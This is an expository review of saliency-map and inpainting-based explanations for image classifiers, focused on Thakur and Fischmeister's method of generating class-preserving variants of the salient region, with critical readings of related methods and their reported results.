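# Explaining an image classifier by generating variants of its salient region

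## What one saliency map leaves out

An image classifier takes an image and returns a score for each class in a fixed list, without giving reasons. Researchers have built many methods to explain these scores. A popular one is the saliency map, which marks the pixels that mattered to a decision. A newer method generates variants of the marked region. It removes the region, uses a second model to refill the gap many times, and keeps the refills that leave the class unchanged. Thakur and Fischmeister (2020) proposed this method in *A generalizable saliency map-based interpretation of model outcome* to obtain what they called a "global perspective" on a decision.

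Thakur and Fischmeister used networks that take an image as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel. The classifier turns this grid into a list of scores and predicts the class with the highest score, such as "broccoli" for a photograph of broccoli. A saliency map of this decision gives every pixel a weight for how much it mattered to the broccoli score. The salient region consists of the pixels whose weights are above a threshold, or a box around those pixels. All the other pixels are the surroundings.

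A generator is a model that has learned from real images to produce new ones. It turns a latent code, which is a list of numbers, into a picture, and different codes give different pictures. A generator can also inpaint, which means filling a missing part of an image with content that fits the rest. If we cut the salient region out of the broccoli photograph and inpaint the hole, we get a variant with the original surroundings and new content in the middle. The new content might be a darker floret, a stalk, or something a person wouldn't recognise. If the classifier still puts the image in the broccoli class, it is a kept variant.

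A local explanation accounts for a classifier's decision on one image, while a global explanation covers how the classifier behaves over many inputs. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) wrote that "The saliency map is a local explanation only" and warned that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map. He contrasted this with linear models, where the same weights relate input to output everywhere. Lipton ran no experiment on the point, but a group at Oregon State University ran into a similar problem in practice. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), the group's retrospective, recounts that they began with global explanations and then returned to single images because the underlying maps were too unreliable to build on.

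### Location without content

Suppose the saliency map of the broccoli photograph highlights one floret. The map shows where the evidence was, but not whether the classifier relied on the floret's colour, bumpy texture or outline, or whether a cauliflower in the same place would have led to the same classification.

Sometimes the location of the salient region is nearly enough to explain a classification. The Oregon State group applied a high-resolution mapping method to a network that classified chest X-rays for COVID-19, and the map sometimes highlighted characters printed on the image, a clear sign that something was wrong. To establish that the network was using the characters as evidence, the group had to change the image. They blurred the chest and left only the printed character sharp, and the network still returned COVID-19. When the map highlights the broccoli in a picture of broccoli,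 nothing looks wrong, so the location tells a reader much less.

The marked region may also change from run to run, because many mapping methods cover random parts of the image and record how the score changes. Thakur and Fischmeister show two saliency maps from repeated runs on one broccoli image that mark non-overlapping regions. They call the results contradictory and criticize the lack of consistency, but this is a single image, and they don't report how often this happens. "Contradictory" may also be too strong. If each region is enough for the classifier by itself, both maps are correct, and the mistake is showing only one of them.

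### Several regions, each of them enough

Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) searched for such cases systematically in *One Explanation is Not Enough*. They divided each image into a grid of 7 by 7 patches and looked for minimal sufficient explanations. A set of patches is a minimal sufficient explanation if the class predicted for the whole image keeps at least 90% of its score when all pixels outside the set are zero, and no smaller set inside it meets that threshold.

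A grid of 49 patches has about 563 trillion subsets, too many to try them all. Shitole and colleagues used two shortcuts, both guided by an ordinary saliency map. Restricted combinatorial search keeps the ten patches with the highest weights and tries combinations of those. Beam search starts with a few single patches. In each round, it extends every set by one patch, trying each of the 15 highest-weighted patches not already in that set. It then runs the classifier on all the candidates and keeps the best few for the next round. The number kept is the beam width. The search ends when the sets reach the 90% mark.

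They ran this on VGGNet, a standard classifier of the time, with validation images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Of these images, 80% had a sufficient explanation of ten patches or fewer, about a fifth of the image's area. The number of distinct explanations per image depended on the search and on whether two explanations could share a patch.

| Search | Mean per image, no overlap | Mean per image, one shared patch | Images with only one, no overlap | Images with only one, one shared patch |
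|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted combinatorial | 1.56 | 3.16 | 87% | 79% |
| Beam, width 3 | 1.72 | 4.18 | 84% | 65% |
| Beam, width 15 | 1.87 | 4.51 | 79% | 59% |

From the widest beam, Shitole and colleagues conclude that an image has about 2 explanations if they may not overlap and about 5 if they may share one patch. However, the paper's means and percentages are inconsistent. For the widest beam without overlap, it gives two as the most common number of explanations per image, but it also reports that 79% of images have exactly one, which would make one the most common number. The group later put the share of images with more than one explanation at about 30%, with one shared patch allowed, which agrees with the percentages. The safer reading is that most images have one sufficient region and a large minority have several.

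In *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023) found several explanations for more images than earlier work had. Instead of using a fixed grid, they moved a circular window over the image, widened it until the visible pixels alone produced the original class, and then trimmed the unnecessary pixels. On ResNet50, another standard classifier, they found more than one non-overlapping explanation for 1,871 of 3,923 ImageNet images, or 48%, while requiring 90% of the original confidence. The beam search of Shitole and colleagues did so for 1,166 of the same images, or 30%. The count depends partly on how much confidence is required, and it rose to 3,590 images, or 92%, when Chockler and colleagues required only that the original class rank first, whatever its score.

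Chockler and colleagues also object that the earlier definition accepts a region once the class's score is high enough, even if another class scores higher. The objection is fair, but it makes little difference at the 90% setting, where 94% of the earlier method's explanations on ImageNet were for the top class. Their best argument for looking beyond one region is a photograph of a tennis player that ResNet50 classified as "racket". Two of the sufficient regions contained part of the racket, but a third was a piece of the player's shorts, and it scored slightly higher than either (0.25 against about 0.23). Anyone who had seen only a map of the racket would have thought the classifier was sound.

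The type of network matters too. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2024), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, counted minimal sufficient explanations for 13 networks on 5,000 images and found averages from 6.8 to 12.6 per image. They state no limit on overlap, so these averages can't be compared with the 2 and the 5. More usefully, they found a difference between networks that a single map does not show. Some networks can reach a confident prediction from any one of several small combinations of patches, while others build confidence from many parts and lose only a little when one is missing.

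Shitole and colleagues drew the alternative regions as a structured attention graph. The top row shows three sufficient regions that overlap as little as possible. Below each are copies with one patch removed, labelled with the classifier's score, and the branches continue downward until the score drops below 40%. In one example, VGGNet had classified a photograph of a seashore as "shopping cart". The graph showed that a coastal fence and its reflection together gave a score above 83%, while the fence without the reflection gave 52%.

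Sixty engineering students took part in the user study, divided at random into three groups. Each participant answered ten questions, each showing two copies of an ImageNet photograph with different parts covered. The participant had to pick the copy that the classifier would be more likely to assign to the photograph's original class. Participants answered once without help and once with an explanation. One group's explanation was the graph, and the other two groups got heatmaps, one from Grad-CAM and the other from I-GOS, which each produce a single saliency map. The graph group averaged 8.6 correct answers out of ten, against 5.4 with I-GOS and 5.3 with Grad-CAM, where guessing would give 5. Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.0001). Participants with the graph were also more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, while those with a heatmap were about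 equally confident either way.

*From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* reports that people took about 70% more time with the graph than with a heatmap, and that an early version did not improve their answers. Answers improved once users could click on an option and see the matching parts of the graph. In a follow-up with 40 new participants, Shitole and colleagues removed either the clicking or the graph below the top row, and scores fell significantly in both cases. A list of sufficient regions is evidently not much help on its own. The study also favoured the graph somewhat, because it used images with several explanations and its questions were about covered patches, which the graph displays. It is good evidence that one map misleads people about such images, but it tells us little about images with only one sufficient region.

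*Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) builds global explanations from minimal sufficient explanations. It collects as many of these as it can find in each image, using irregular patches instead of the square grid.

### Changing the region and keeping the rest

All these searches keep a region and blank or blur the rest, so they show what is enough against an empty background. A classifier can behave differently when the background is restored. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) reports a set of pixels that is sufficient for "ladybug", but adding just 20 more pixels from the original image changes the class to "adolescent newt (eft)". Blanking the rest also cannot show what other content in the region would have produced the same class.

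Thakur and Fischmeister instead keep the surroundings fixed and change the region, to find what else could have stood there without changing the class the classifier assigns. On their conference poster, they describe the target as the distribution of acceptable variations, meaning the whole range of replacements that preserve the class. One successful replacement is only a sample from that distribution.

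If the surroundings contain a second region sufficient for the class, the classifier may predict that class with almost any content in place of the salient region, and the kept variants then reveal little about the region. The Oregon State group found such images, including one of a school bus in which a small patch was enough for a confident prediction, but removing that patch did not lower the confidence. A user of the method therefore has reason to look for other sufficient regions before reading much into the variants.

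Thakur and Fischmeister released the method as a preprint in June 2020 and published it in the proceedings of the 25th International Conference on Pattern Recognition (ICPR 2020, held online in January 2021), pages 4099–4106. They tested the variants in detail on one photograph, of a lynx. The procedure has these steps:

1. Compute a saliency map for the predicted class and draw a box around the salient region.
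2. Remove the content of the box and leave the surroundings as they are.
3. Draw many random latent codes and adjust each until the generator's picture fits the surroundings.
4. Paste the matching part of each picture into the box to make a variant.
5. Run the classifier on every variant and keep those that stay in the original class.
6. Compare the kept variants with the original region and with one another, to see what changes and what recurs.

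## Choosing the region to vary

The variants can differ from the original only inside the salient region, so a badly chosen region spoils every later step. Thakur and Fischmeister adapted their saliency map from Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation, a method that Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced in *RISE* (2018). It needs only the classifier's input and output.

### Random masks weighted by the score

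RISE covers random parts of an image thousands of times and records the class score each time. A pixel's weight is the average score of the masked images in which it was visible. Suppose we put four masks over the broccoli photograph. The floret is visible under two of them, with scores of 0.9 and 0.7, and hidden under the other two, with scores of 0.1 and 0.2. The floret's weight is therefore 0.8. A patch of tablecloth that was visible when the scores were 0.9 and 0.1 gets a weight of 0.5.

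In symbols, the weight S of pixel λ is

S(λ) ≈ 1 / (N · E[M]) · Σ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(λ)

where I is the image, Mᵢ is the i-th of N masks, f is the class score, ⊙ multiplies image and mask pixel by pixel, and E[M] is the average mask value. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) notes that this equals the average described above only for masks of zeros and ones. RISE's masks also have values in between, because of how it makes them.

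Switching each pixel on or off separately would allow far too many masks, and scattered pixel changes can move the score erratically. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore drew masks on a 7 by 7 grid, turning each cell on with probability one half. They enlarged the grid to 256 by 256 pixels with bilinear interpolation, which blurs the cell borders, and cropped a 224 by 224 piece at a random offset. They used 4,000 masks per image for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50.

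RISE works on any classifier because it needs no access to the network's internals. For this reason, *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) still uses it, with 4,000 masks, as a control for methods that read those internals.

The drawback of RISE is that its maps are noisy. Petsiuk and colleagues show maps in which parts of the background stay highlighted, which they attribute partly to the limited number of masks. *GeoXplain* (2026) measured this effect on weather models by comparing RISE maps made from independent sets of masks. The average correlation between maps was about 0.06 with 32 masks and 0.68 with 1,024. The test covered only nine cases, none of them photographs, but it suggests that a box chosen from a RISE map could easily be in a different place on the next run.

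### The mask update of Thakur and Fischmeister

Thakur and Fischmeister wanted a usable map from about 1,000 classifier runs. RISE draws all its masks independently, whereas they start from one random mask and update it after every run. The mask is a grid of 8 by 8 cells, each on or off. If the score is high, the visible cells probably contain the evidence, so the algorithm keeps most of them. If the score is low, the evidence is probably hidden, so it uncovers more of the hidden cells. One round goes as follows:

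1. Enlarge the mask to the size of the image with bilinear interpolation.
2. Multiply the image by the enlarged mask and compute the class score p.
3. Pick a share p of the on-cells at random and keep them on.
4. Pick a share 1 − p of the off-cells at random and switch them on.
5. Switch every other cell off.
6. Multiply the value of each on-cell by p, and set each off-cell to zero.
7. Compute the mask's total variation V, which is the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels, and add η · ΔV · Δp to the mask. Here Δ means the change since the previous round, and η is a step size.

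For example, a mask might have 24 cells on and 40 off, with a class score of 0.75. The algorithm keeps 18 of the 24 on-cells and switches on 10 of the 40 off-cells, so the new mask has 28 cells on and 36 off. If the 18 kept cells had a value of 1, they now have a value of 0.75.

The 10 new cells had a value of zero, and multiplying by 0.75 leaves them at zero, so they count as on but the image behind them stays black. If the pseudocode ran exactly as printed and the score stayed at 0.75, only about one of the original 24 cells would still be visible after ten rounds, with a value below 0.06. The correction in the last step doesn't obviously help. ΔV and Δp are single numbers, so their product raises or lowers all cells equally, including those that are supposed to be off. The paper also describes a heavy penalty when the score barely changes, but a product with Δp is close to zero in that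 case.

The program that produced the published maps presumably did something that the pseudocode omits. Setting each newly switched-on cell to 1 before the multiplication would be a natural fix, but this is a guess at what the program did.

With or without the repair, each round of the update multiplies the distance between the number of on-cells and 32 by 2p − 1, which shrinks it from 8 to 4 in the example. Unless the score stays near 0 or 1, the mask therefore moves towards having half its cells on, whether the evidence is a single floret or the whole plate. Since the number of on-cells does not measure the size of the evidence, the size of the salient region depends on the cell values and the threshold applied to them.

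### Measuring whether a map is right

Petsiuk and colleagues also proposed two measures of a saliency map's quality, and Thakur and Fischmeister adopted both. To compute the deletion score, we set pixels to zero in order of weight, heaviest first, plot the class score against the fraction of pixels removed, and take the area under the curve. If the class score goes from 0.8 to 0.4 to 0.1 to 0 as we remove the image in thirds, the area is 0.30. A low value is good because it means the class score fell early.

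The insertion score works in the opposite direction. We start with a heavily blurred copy of the image, restore the sharp pixels in order of weight, and again take the area under the curve. A higher score is better. Petsiuk and colleagues chose a blurred start because a classifier might label an oval piece of image on a plain grey canvas as a balloon. For deletion, they set pixels to a constant value because a good classifier can often infer the content of a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

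A third measure, intersection over union (IOU), compares the map with a human annotation. It divides the area two boxes share by the total area they cover together. Two equal boxes that overlap by half have an IOU of one third. Thakur and Fischmeister computed the IOU of the box around the salient region and the annotated box around the object. They call this the pointing game, although that is the name of a simpler test that only checks whether the pixel with the highest weight lies inside the annotated box.

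They compared their maps with RISE and three other methods. Grad-CAM works from the activations and gradients inside the network. LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's scores for altered copies of one image. Guided backpropagation traces the class score back through the network to individual pixels. The test images came from ImageNet and from MS-COCO, a collection of annotated photographs of everyday objects, but the paper doesn't say how many images it used. The insertion scores, in percent, were:

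| Classifier, images | Thakur and Fischmeister | RISE | Grad-CAM | LIME | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, MS-COCO | 75.53 | 73.71 | 55.08 | 46.27 | 38.96 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 63.16 | 60.32 | 58.57 | 45.89 | 49.37 |
| VGG16, MS-COCO | 64.64 | 62.88 | 40.03 | 37.94 | 38.96 |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 58.72 | 59.47 | 51.59 | 45.75 | 49.20 |
| InceptionV3, MS-COCO | 66.25 | 65.87 | 62.43 | 53.59 | 39.62 |
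| InceptionV3, ImageNet | 67.43 | 65.12 | 60.99 | 45.76 | 49.12 |

The deletion scores, also in percent, were:

| Classifier, images | Thakur and Fischmeister | RISE | Grad-CAM | LIME | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, MS-COCO | 1.80 | 4.14 | 6.95 | 7.02 | 4.25 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 11.48 | 13.04 | 18.22 | 15.86 | 3.54 |
| VGG16, MS-COCO | 4.49 | 5.00 | 10.07 | 7.06 | 4.25 |
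| VGG16, ImageNet | 12.23 | 12.66 | 15.75 | 16.23 | 3.13 |
| InceptionV3, MS-COCO | 5.88 | 5.00 | 4.83 | 6.41 | 6.00 |
| InceptionV3, ImageNet | 6.34 | 10.25 | 11.31 | 13.32 | 4.27 |

Thakur and Fischmeister conclude that their method does better than the others on both datasets and all three classifiers. The insertion scores mostly support this, as their method leads in five of six rows and RISE is ahead only for VGG16 on ImageNet (59.47 against 58.72). On deletion, where lower is better, their method has the best score in only one row. Guided backpropagation scores much lower on ImageNet with every classifier, and both RISE and Grad-CAM do better with InceptionV3 on MS-COCO. Guided backpropagation's insertion and deletion scores on MS-COCO are the same with ResNet50 as with VGG16, which looks like a copying error.

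The overlap results are mixed too:

| Classifier | Thakur and Fischmeister | RISE | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 79.01 | 74.9 | 69.11 | 57.29 |
| VGG16 | 78.0 | 81.12 | 62.31 | 51.17 |
| InceptionV3 | 76.0 | 63.23 | 57.54 | 48.21 |

The text claims a lead of at least 5% over RISE on every classifier, but RISE wins on VGG16.

RISE may also perform better than these tables indicate. On ImageNet, Petsiuk and colleagues reported an insertion score of 72.67 and a deletion score of 10.76 for ResNet50, and 66.63 and 9.80 for VGG16. All four are better than the scores Thakur and Fischmeister report for their own method. The images and settings probably differed, so this doesn't prove that RISE is better, but it leaves little reason to prefer the newer map on accuracy. Its speed advantage is better supported. On honey bee images chosen to include at least one distracting object,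 it levelled off in less than half as many iterations as RISE.

For choosing a region to vary, overlap is the least useful of the three measures. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises cars by the road beneath them, where a map that correctly marks the road gets a poor overlap score. *Grounding Image Composition with Label-Conditioned Visual Evidence* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in a classifier of photographic composition, where masks over the whole image lowered the class score more than masks that agreed better with people's choices. This result also shows a risk in judging a region by how far its removal lowers the score, since covering more of the image will usually lower it further.

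### Letting a generator help choose the region

RISE and the mask update of Thakur and Fischmeister both black out parts of the image, which makes it unlike the classifier's training images. Some of the change in score may therefore come from the black patches themselves. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, instead fill the missing parts with a generator while they search for the salient region. They call the method FIDO, for Fill-In the DropOut region.

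FIDO uses a mask z with one entry per pixel, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 replaces it with generated content x̂. The mixed image is

φ(x, z) = z ⊙ x + (1 − z) ⊙ x̂

FIDO measures the classifier's confidence in class c by the log-odds, s = log p − log(1 − p), where p is the probability the classifier assigns to c. The log-odds are 0 when p is 0.5, about 2.2 when p is 0.9, and about 4.6 when p is 0.99.

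Chang and colleagues took two objectives from earlier work by Dabkowski and Gal. The smallest deletion region is the smallest region whose replacement brings the score down. The smallest supporting region is the smallest region that keeps the score up when everything else is replaced. FIDO finds them by minimising

L(deletion) = E[ s(φ(x, z)) + λ · ‖1 − z‖₁ ]

L(supporting) = E[ −s(φ(x, z)) + λ · ‖z‖₁ ]

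where ‖1 − z‖₁ counts the replaced pixels, ‖z‖₁ counts the kept ones, and λ is the price per pixel. The paper prints the two size penalties the other way round. Since z = 1 keeps a pixel, the printed versions would reward replacing the whole image in the deletion objective and keeping the whole image in the supporting one. This is almost certainly a slip in notation.

The E stands for an average over random masks. FIDO gives every pixel its own probability of staying, starting at 0.5. In each round it draws a batch of masks, fills the holes, runs the classifier, and uses gradients to adjust the probabilities. After 300 rounds, or about a minute on one graphics processor, the probabilities form the saliency map. To suppress stray specks, Chang and colleagues optimised a coarser 56-by-56 grid and penalised differences between neighbouring pixels. Unlike RISE, FIDO has to compute gradients through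 the classifier.

They compared six ways of filling the holes. Three ignore the surroundings:

- mean, the average colour of the training images
- blur, a heavily blurred copy of the original
- random, random colours

The other three use the pixels that are still visible:

- local, the average of the visible pixels in a 15 by 15 window
- VAE, a variational autoencoder trained to complete images
- CA, the Contextual Attention GAN, a network trained to inpaint by drawing on the texture of the visible parts

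On 1,000 images with randomly removed pixels, the classifier gave the correct class higher probabilities when VAE or CA filled in the missing pixels than when any other method did.

The deletion objective is closer to generating variants, since both replace the region and keep the surroundings. But Chang and colleagues saw more artifacts in its maps than in those from the supporting objective, so they used the supporting objective for the rest of their experiments. They suspect that lowering a score is too easy, because a change can push the image towards any of the 999 other ImageNet classes. The supporting objective finds a region that is enough for the classifier to recognize the class, but it doesn't test whether the surroundings would also be enough.

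On 1,971 ImageNet images, Chang and colleagues measured how much of the selected region fell outside the annotated box around the object. FIDO with the CA fill had the smallest share outside. On another 1,533 images, which ResNet had classified correctly, they replaced pixels in order of their weight and counted how many it took to lower the score by a given percentage. FIDO with CA needed the fewest. In this test CA also filled in the replaced pixels, which favours maps made with CA, as they acknowledge. The local and VAE versions had no such advantage and still did better than the versions with simple fills.

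In the largest test, on 50,000 images, FIDO with CA was the worst of the six fills on one measure and the best on another. Chang and colleagues first drew the smallest box around all selected pixels and counted it as correct if its IOU with an annotated box was above 0.5. FIDO with CA was wrong on 57.0% of images, compared with 46.7% for the local fill, which did best, and 46.9% for a centred box covering half the image. They then cropped each image to the box, enlarged the crop and ran the classifier on it, using a measure that is lower, and therefore better, for smaller boxes and higher class scores. FIDO with CA scored −0.021, and the next best fill scored 0.433.

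The two results are consistent if FIDO selects compact evidence instead of whole objects. In one photograph of a tench, a freshwater fish, it marked parts of the net around the fish. The net belongs in the region if the user wants to know what the classifier relied on, but a user who expects the variants to show alternative fish will get alternative nets as well.

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object to explaining one black box with another, because the result may come from the generator's biases. They are criticizing methods that generate counterfactual images, but the objection applies equally to FIDO. A simple safeguard is to repeat the analysis with a different kind of generator. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026), which removed objects from scenes to see how descriptions changed,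 regenerated 1,306 scenes with a second inpainting model. The main result held, but the two generators could still give different results for a single box on a single image.

### What newer searches have changed

FIDO's λ controls the size of the region only indirectly, and a low value leaves specks across the map. An alternative is to fix the size in advance. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces this idea to extremal perturbations, a method that looks for the best mask with a given area.

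Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, cut the image into 64 irregular pieces and search for the best set of exactly eight, out of about 4.4 billion possible sets. Their algorithm, TRACE, draws 32 sets per round and scores each with the rest of the image replaced by a fixed baseline. It then makes the pieces in the seven best sets more likely to be drawn again. Five rounds take at most 160 classifier runs. Thakur and Fischmeister's update tries one mask per round and picks the surviving cells at random, so it can't compare masks to find which cells mattered.

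Gu and colleagues used these sets to improve greedy search, which ranks the pieces by repeatedly adding the one that raises the score most. Greedy search can miss two pieces that work only in combination. On ResNet-101, a larger relative of ResNet50, starting from the TRACE set raised the insertion score from 0.8407 to 0.8478 on images from their Correct set, with somewhat fewer classifier runs, but the deletion score worsened from 0.1301 to 0.1420. The gain is small, and the user has to choose the number of pieces beforehand. For generating variants, the more useful result is that TRACE finds a compact region with little computation.

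Kelly and colleagues use ReX, a tool that divides an image into four parts and tests every combination of visible and blanked parts. It subdivides the combinations that preserve the class and repeats the process from other random divisions. ReX ranks pixels highest when they appear often in successful combinations, then uses the ranking to extract a minimal set of pixels sufficient for the class. It can also compute a complete explanation, a minimal set that is sufficient for the class and whose removal from the original image changes the class. Complete explanations are generally larger. They suit the variants better because the surroundings alone can't preserve the class, at least when the region contains only the baseline value.

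Other recent work takes the region's shape from a segmentation model or adapts it during editing. Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, studied a detector of harbour seals in drone photographs. They outlined each detected seal with the Segment Anything Model, a general tool for cutting out objects, and inpainted the outlined area. *MaskDiME* (2026) adapts the region while a diffusion model edits the image, guided by the classifier's gradients. Its edits are meant to change the class, so its regions may not suit a search for variants that preserve the class.

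### Drawing the boundary

Thakur and Fischmeister don't say what threshold they used to get the box from their map, although it can matter a great deal. When Chang and colleagues combined an older mask method with the CA generator, the combination's localisation error on 1,000 images ranged from 57.5% to 90.2% depending on the threshold. The best threshold also varies with the type of map. On held-out images, they found it was the map's average weight for Grad-CAM and twice the average for another method. Testing the region is safer than relying on a fixed threshold. A user can lower the threshold until the classifier predicts the class from the region alone and stops predicting it when the region is replaced.

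In the seal study, replacing the animals with ice or water eliminated all detections in 36 of 44 images. In the other eight, something outside the outlines or in the new content still produced a detection, so variants of the outlined regions in those images would need to be interpreted more carefully.

A box is simple to cut out and refill, but it can include a lot of irrelevant content. Suppose the salient region consists of two cells of an 8 by 8 grid, one in the second row and column and the other in the sixth row and column. The cells cover 3% of the image, while the smallest box around them covers 39%. A single stray cell enlarges the box in the same way, so it makes sense to remove isolated specks before drawing it.

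A free shape avoids the extra content, but its outline may itself carry information. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues tried to replace seals with boats. The inpainting produced a plausible boat in 20 of 44 images, and the detector still classified half of those as seals. They attribute this to similar textures and contours. The seal-shaped holes may also have forced the boats into a seal's outline, which would be an effect of the region and not of the detector. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues warn that an outline too wide or too narrow changes what gets edited, and they recommend boxes for large-scale work because outlining takes extra computation. Widening a free shape by a few pixels would at least remove the original edge.

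When an image has several regions that are each sufficient for the classification, one box is seldom enough. It is better to start by refilling them all together. If the class disappears, the user can then vary one region while keeping neutral content in the others. The regions may also interact. In some drone photographs, removing one seal raised the detector's confidence in a neighbouring seal.

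If the region is too large, the generator has few surrounding pixels to match, and most of its refills will probably lose the class. The few variants that keep it differ from the original in many ways, so it is hard to tell which features mattered. If the region is too small, the surroundings still contain most of the evidence for the class, so nearly any refill keeps it. If half a floret is left outside the box, the generator will draw the other half, so the variants look alike whatever the classifier relies on. Thakur and Fischmeister found that more variants kept the class as they shrank the box, which we would expect even if the content of the box didn't matter. An acceptance rate therefore means little without the size of the region, and rates for different images are comparable only when the regions are similar in size.

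## Refilling the region: the original procedure and its test

The next step is to fill the box with new content that fits the surroundings. Thakur and Fischmeister borrowed a technique from *Semantic Image Inpainting with Perceptual and Contextual Losses* by Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2016). Yeh and colleagues wanted to repair damaged pictures, such as a portrait with the middle of the face missing, where copying nearby skin into the hole would not restore the nose.

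### Searching for a latent code

The technique starts from a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks that learn by competing. The generator G turns a latent code z into a picture. The discriminator D takes a picture and returns the probability that it is real. D learns to tell training images h from generated ones, while G learns to fool it:

min over G, max over D: E[ log D(h) ] + E[ log(1 − D(G(z))) ]

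The generator of Yeh and colleagues turns a code of 100 numbers into a picture of 64 by 64 pixels, which has 12,288 colour values. It can therefore produce only a tiny part of all possible pictures, and training has made that part resemble the training images. This is why they search among codes rather than pixels. They argue that changing the pixels of a damaged picture until D accepts it may not produce a realistic picture.

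A random code gives a picture that has nothing to do with the damaged one, so the code needs adjusting:

1. Draw a random code and generate a picture from it.
2. Add up two losses. The context loss measures how far the picture differs from the original around the hole, and the prior loss measures how fake it looks to D.
3. Use backpropagation to find how a small change in each of the 100 numbers would alter the total, and change the code to lower it. G and D stay fixed.
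4. Stop after 1,500 rounds.
5. Cut the part that covers the hole out of the final picture and blend it into the original.

With I for the original image, the losses are

L(context) = Σ W ⊙ |G(z) − I|

L(prior) = 0.003 · log(1 − D(G(z)))

where W gives each pixel a weight. Yeh and colleagues used absolute differences because squared ones gave less sharp pictures. The prior loss counts for little. If D's probability that the picture is real rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the total falls by only about 0.005. Without it, however, some fills came out implausible.

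The first version of the method gave every pixel outside the hole the same weight. The 2017 version gives more weight to pixels close to the hole, where the new content has to match the existing colours. The weight of a known pixel is the share of the 7 by 7 window around it that is missing, and pixels inside the hole have a weight of zero.

For a known pixel right beside a long, straight edge of the hole, three of the seven rows in its window lie in the hole, so 21 of 49 pixels are missing and the weight is 3/7. The weight drops to 2/7 one row further out, then to 1/7, and then to zero four pixels from the hole, where the window no longer reaches it. The search therefore has to match only a rim three pixels wide. What the generator draws farther from the hole than this rim has no effect on the context loss and doesn't appear in the result.

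The generated content often had the right structure but slightly wrong brightness. Yeh and colleagues corrected this with Poisson blending, which keeps the differences between neighbouring generated pixels and matches the brightness at the border to the surroundings. If a generated cheek is uniformly 20 levels too dark, its internal differences are already right, so blending brightens the whole cheek by 20 levels.

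### How well the search fills a hole

Yeh and colleagues trained one generator on CelebA, a collection of 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces, after setting aside 2,000 for testing. They removed either a large central block or a random 80% of the pixels from the test images. The completed images mostly looked like convincing faces, though not always like the originals.

They compared the latent search with a context encoder, an earlier network that predicts the missing content in one pass. In one example, the context encoder's fill had visible flaws but was closer to the original pixel by pixel. Its peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a measure of this closeness, was 24.71 decibels, against 22.98 for the latent search, which had drawn a different hairstyle. We want differences like this when generating variants, although they count against a repair.

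On photographs of house numbers, the search sometimes turned a 6 into a 3, or a 3 into a 5. Yeh and colleagues list this as a limitation, which arises because the surrounding image doesn't determine what was missing. It would matter less when explaining a digit classifier, because the classifier should assign most of these fills to another class, which would exclude them from the kept variants.

The dependence on the generator is more serious. The search failed on hats, sunglasses and half-visible faces, which were rare in the training images. Yeh and colleagues also judged their GAN good enough for faces but too small for complex scenes, which make up most of ImageNet.

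Sogancioglu, Belli and colleagues (2018) tested the search independently in *Chest X-ray Inpainting with Deep Generative Models*. They compared it with a context encoder and with Contextual Attention, the network that FIDO also used to fill holes. They trained all three on 1.2 million patches of healthy X-rays, and each filled the middle 64 by 64 pixels of a 128 by 128 patch. A medical researcher with more than 20 years of experience then looked at pairs of X-rays and tried to pick the unaltered one.

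| Method | Mean PSNR on 880 healthy patches | Unaltered X-ray identified |
|---|---|---|
| Latent search | 33.85 | 66.66% |
| Context encoder | 26.31 | 59.45% |
| Contextual Attention | 31.80 | 37.03% |

The latent search had the lowest pixel error, but its fills were the easiest to spot, so a low pixel error evidently doesn't guarantee a fill that looks real. The test used one observer and only 160 pairs across all three methods, so the gap between the latent search and the context encoder could be chance. The gap between the latent search and Contextual Attention is less likely to be chance.

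Sogancioglu and colleagues also filled regions that had contained lung nodules. The generators were trained only on healthy lungs, so the fills usually looked healthy. But when part of the abnormality remained visible outside the hole, some fills extended it into the hole, and the latent search did worse than the other two methods in these cases.

### The version of Thakur and Fischmeister

Thakur and Fischmeister represent the box by a mask B, which is 1 inside the box and 0 outside. From B they make a reconstruction mask R by swapping the zeros and ones and blurring the result with a square window. R is meant to give pixels near the box more influence than pixels far away. They print the following formulas:

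L(context) = (I ⊙ (1 − R)) − (G(z) ⊙ (1 − R))

L(discriminative) = −D(G(z))

z′ = argmin over z of { L(context) + L(discriminative) }

I(reconstructed) = I ⊙ (1 − B) + B ⊙ G(z′)

The last formula pastes the generated content into the box and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. They repeat the search from k random starting codes, whose numbers are drawn from a standard normal distribution, and run the classifier on the k variants.

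The printed formula for the context loss gives a grid of differences rather than a single number. The text calls the loss a squared error, so the program presumably squared the differences and then summed or averaged them. The choice matters because the discriminative loss has no small factor in front of it. A rise in D from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the total loss by 0.4, about 80 times as much as in the version of Yeh and colleagues. That is still small compared with a sum over thousands of pixels, but if the program took an average, it could outweigh the context loss, and the search would then produce pictures that score high on D but don't fit the photograph.

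The paste formula also omits the blending, so a seam can remain along the edge of the box. A person may ignore this faint rectangle, but it is part of the classifier's input and could lower the class score regardless of what the box contains.

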